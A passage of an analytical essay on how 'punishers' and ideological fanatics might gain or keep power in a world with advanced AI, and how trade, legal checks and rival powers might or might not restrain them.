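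Althaus and colleagues doubt that an AI could get fanatics, who often seem to want most of all to be proved right, to question their values. To change his mind, a man who has tortured thousands of people for his faith would have to accept that he did it for nothing. An AI that cared about his feelings might choose not to challenge his beliefs. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky once suggested that terrorists careful enough to build a superintelligent AI that served them would also be humble enough to question their own values. Althaus and colleagues reply that terrorists could steal one instead. They see some hope in telling a fanatic that if he is right, learning more can only confirm his beliefs.

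Trade could restrain some punishers. People who hate the floggings might pay the first guard to stop, since he would be almost as satisfied with wine. The second guard is harder to buy off, particularly once he is rich and already has 990 million that he can't use. Althaus and colleagues say that fanatics may see any compromise as a betrayal, so offering them money could make things worse. Paying punishers to stop also gives people a reason to become crueller. Althaus and colleagues mention a discussion between the philosopher William MacAskill and the interviewer Rob Wiblin about agents who might change their own preferences to favour suffering, so that others would have to offer them more.

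A trade that both sides like can still be bad for somebody else. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes people who would each spend all their resources on simulations of themselves, but who agree to make something they all value instead. Each person values it a thousand times less than the simulations but gets a million times as much of it, so by their own standards everyone is a thousand times better off. This is attractive if they all value happiness. But if a million punishers each have their own worst enemy and all mildly dislike the same minority, they could agree to punish the minority instead of their separate enemies.

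Other people's power may restrain a punisher more dependably than their money does. An Alabama jury awarded a man $4 million in punitive damages because BMW had sold him a repainted car as new, which had cost him about $4,000. The state's supreme court cut the award to $2 million, and in 1996 the US Supreme Court ruled that even this was grossly excessive. According to Sunstein and colleagues, judges set aside as many as a fifth of punitive awards, but a punisher who controls the appeal courts doesn't face this restraint.

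Fanatics also have disadvantages in competing for power. They quarrel with potential allies, reject inconvenient evidence and drive out talented people, as Nazi Germany did with its Jewish physicists. Althaus and colleagues count only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as clearly governed by fanatical ideologies, and together these countries produce about half a per cent of the world's economic output. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus give a 74 per cent chance that several powers will share control of transformative AI rather than one dominating.

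But keeping a punisher from taking over the world may not save the people he already controls. If the world's resources come to a billion units, the second guard needs only 1 per cent to reach his total. Even if his rivals owned the other 99 per cent, they would still have to invade to stop him. Foreign armies ended the rule of the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, but Stalin and Mao stayed in power until they died. North Korea's economy is tiny, but it has nuclear weapons, and no government has tried to close its prison camps by force.
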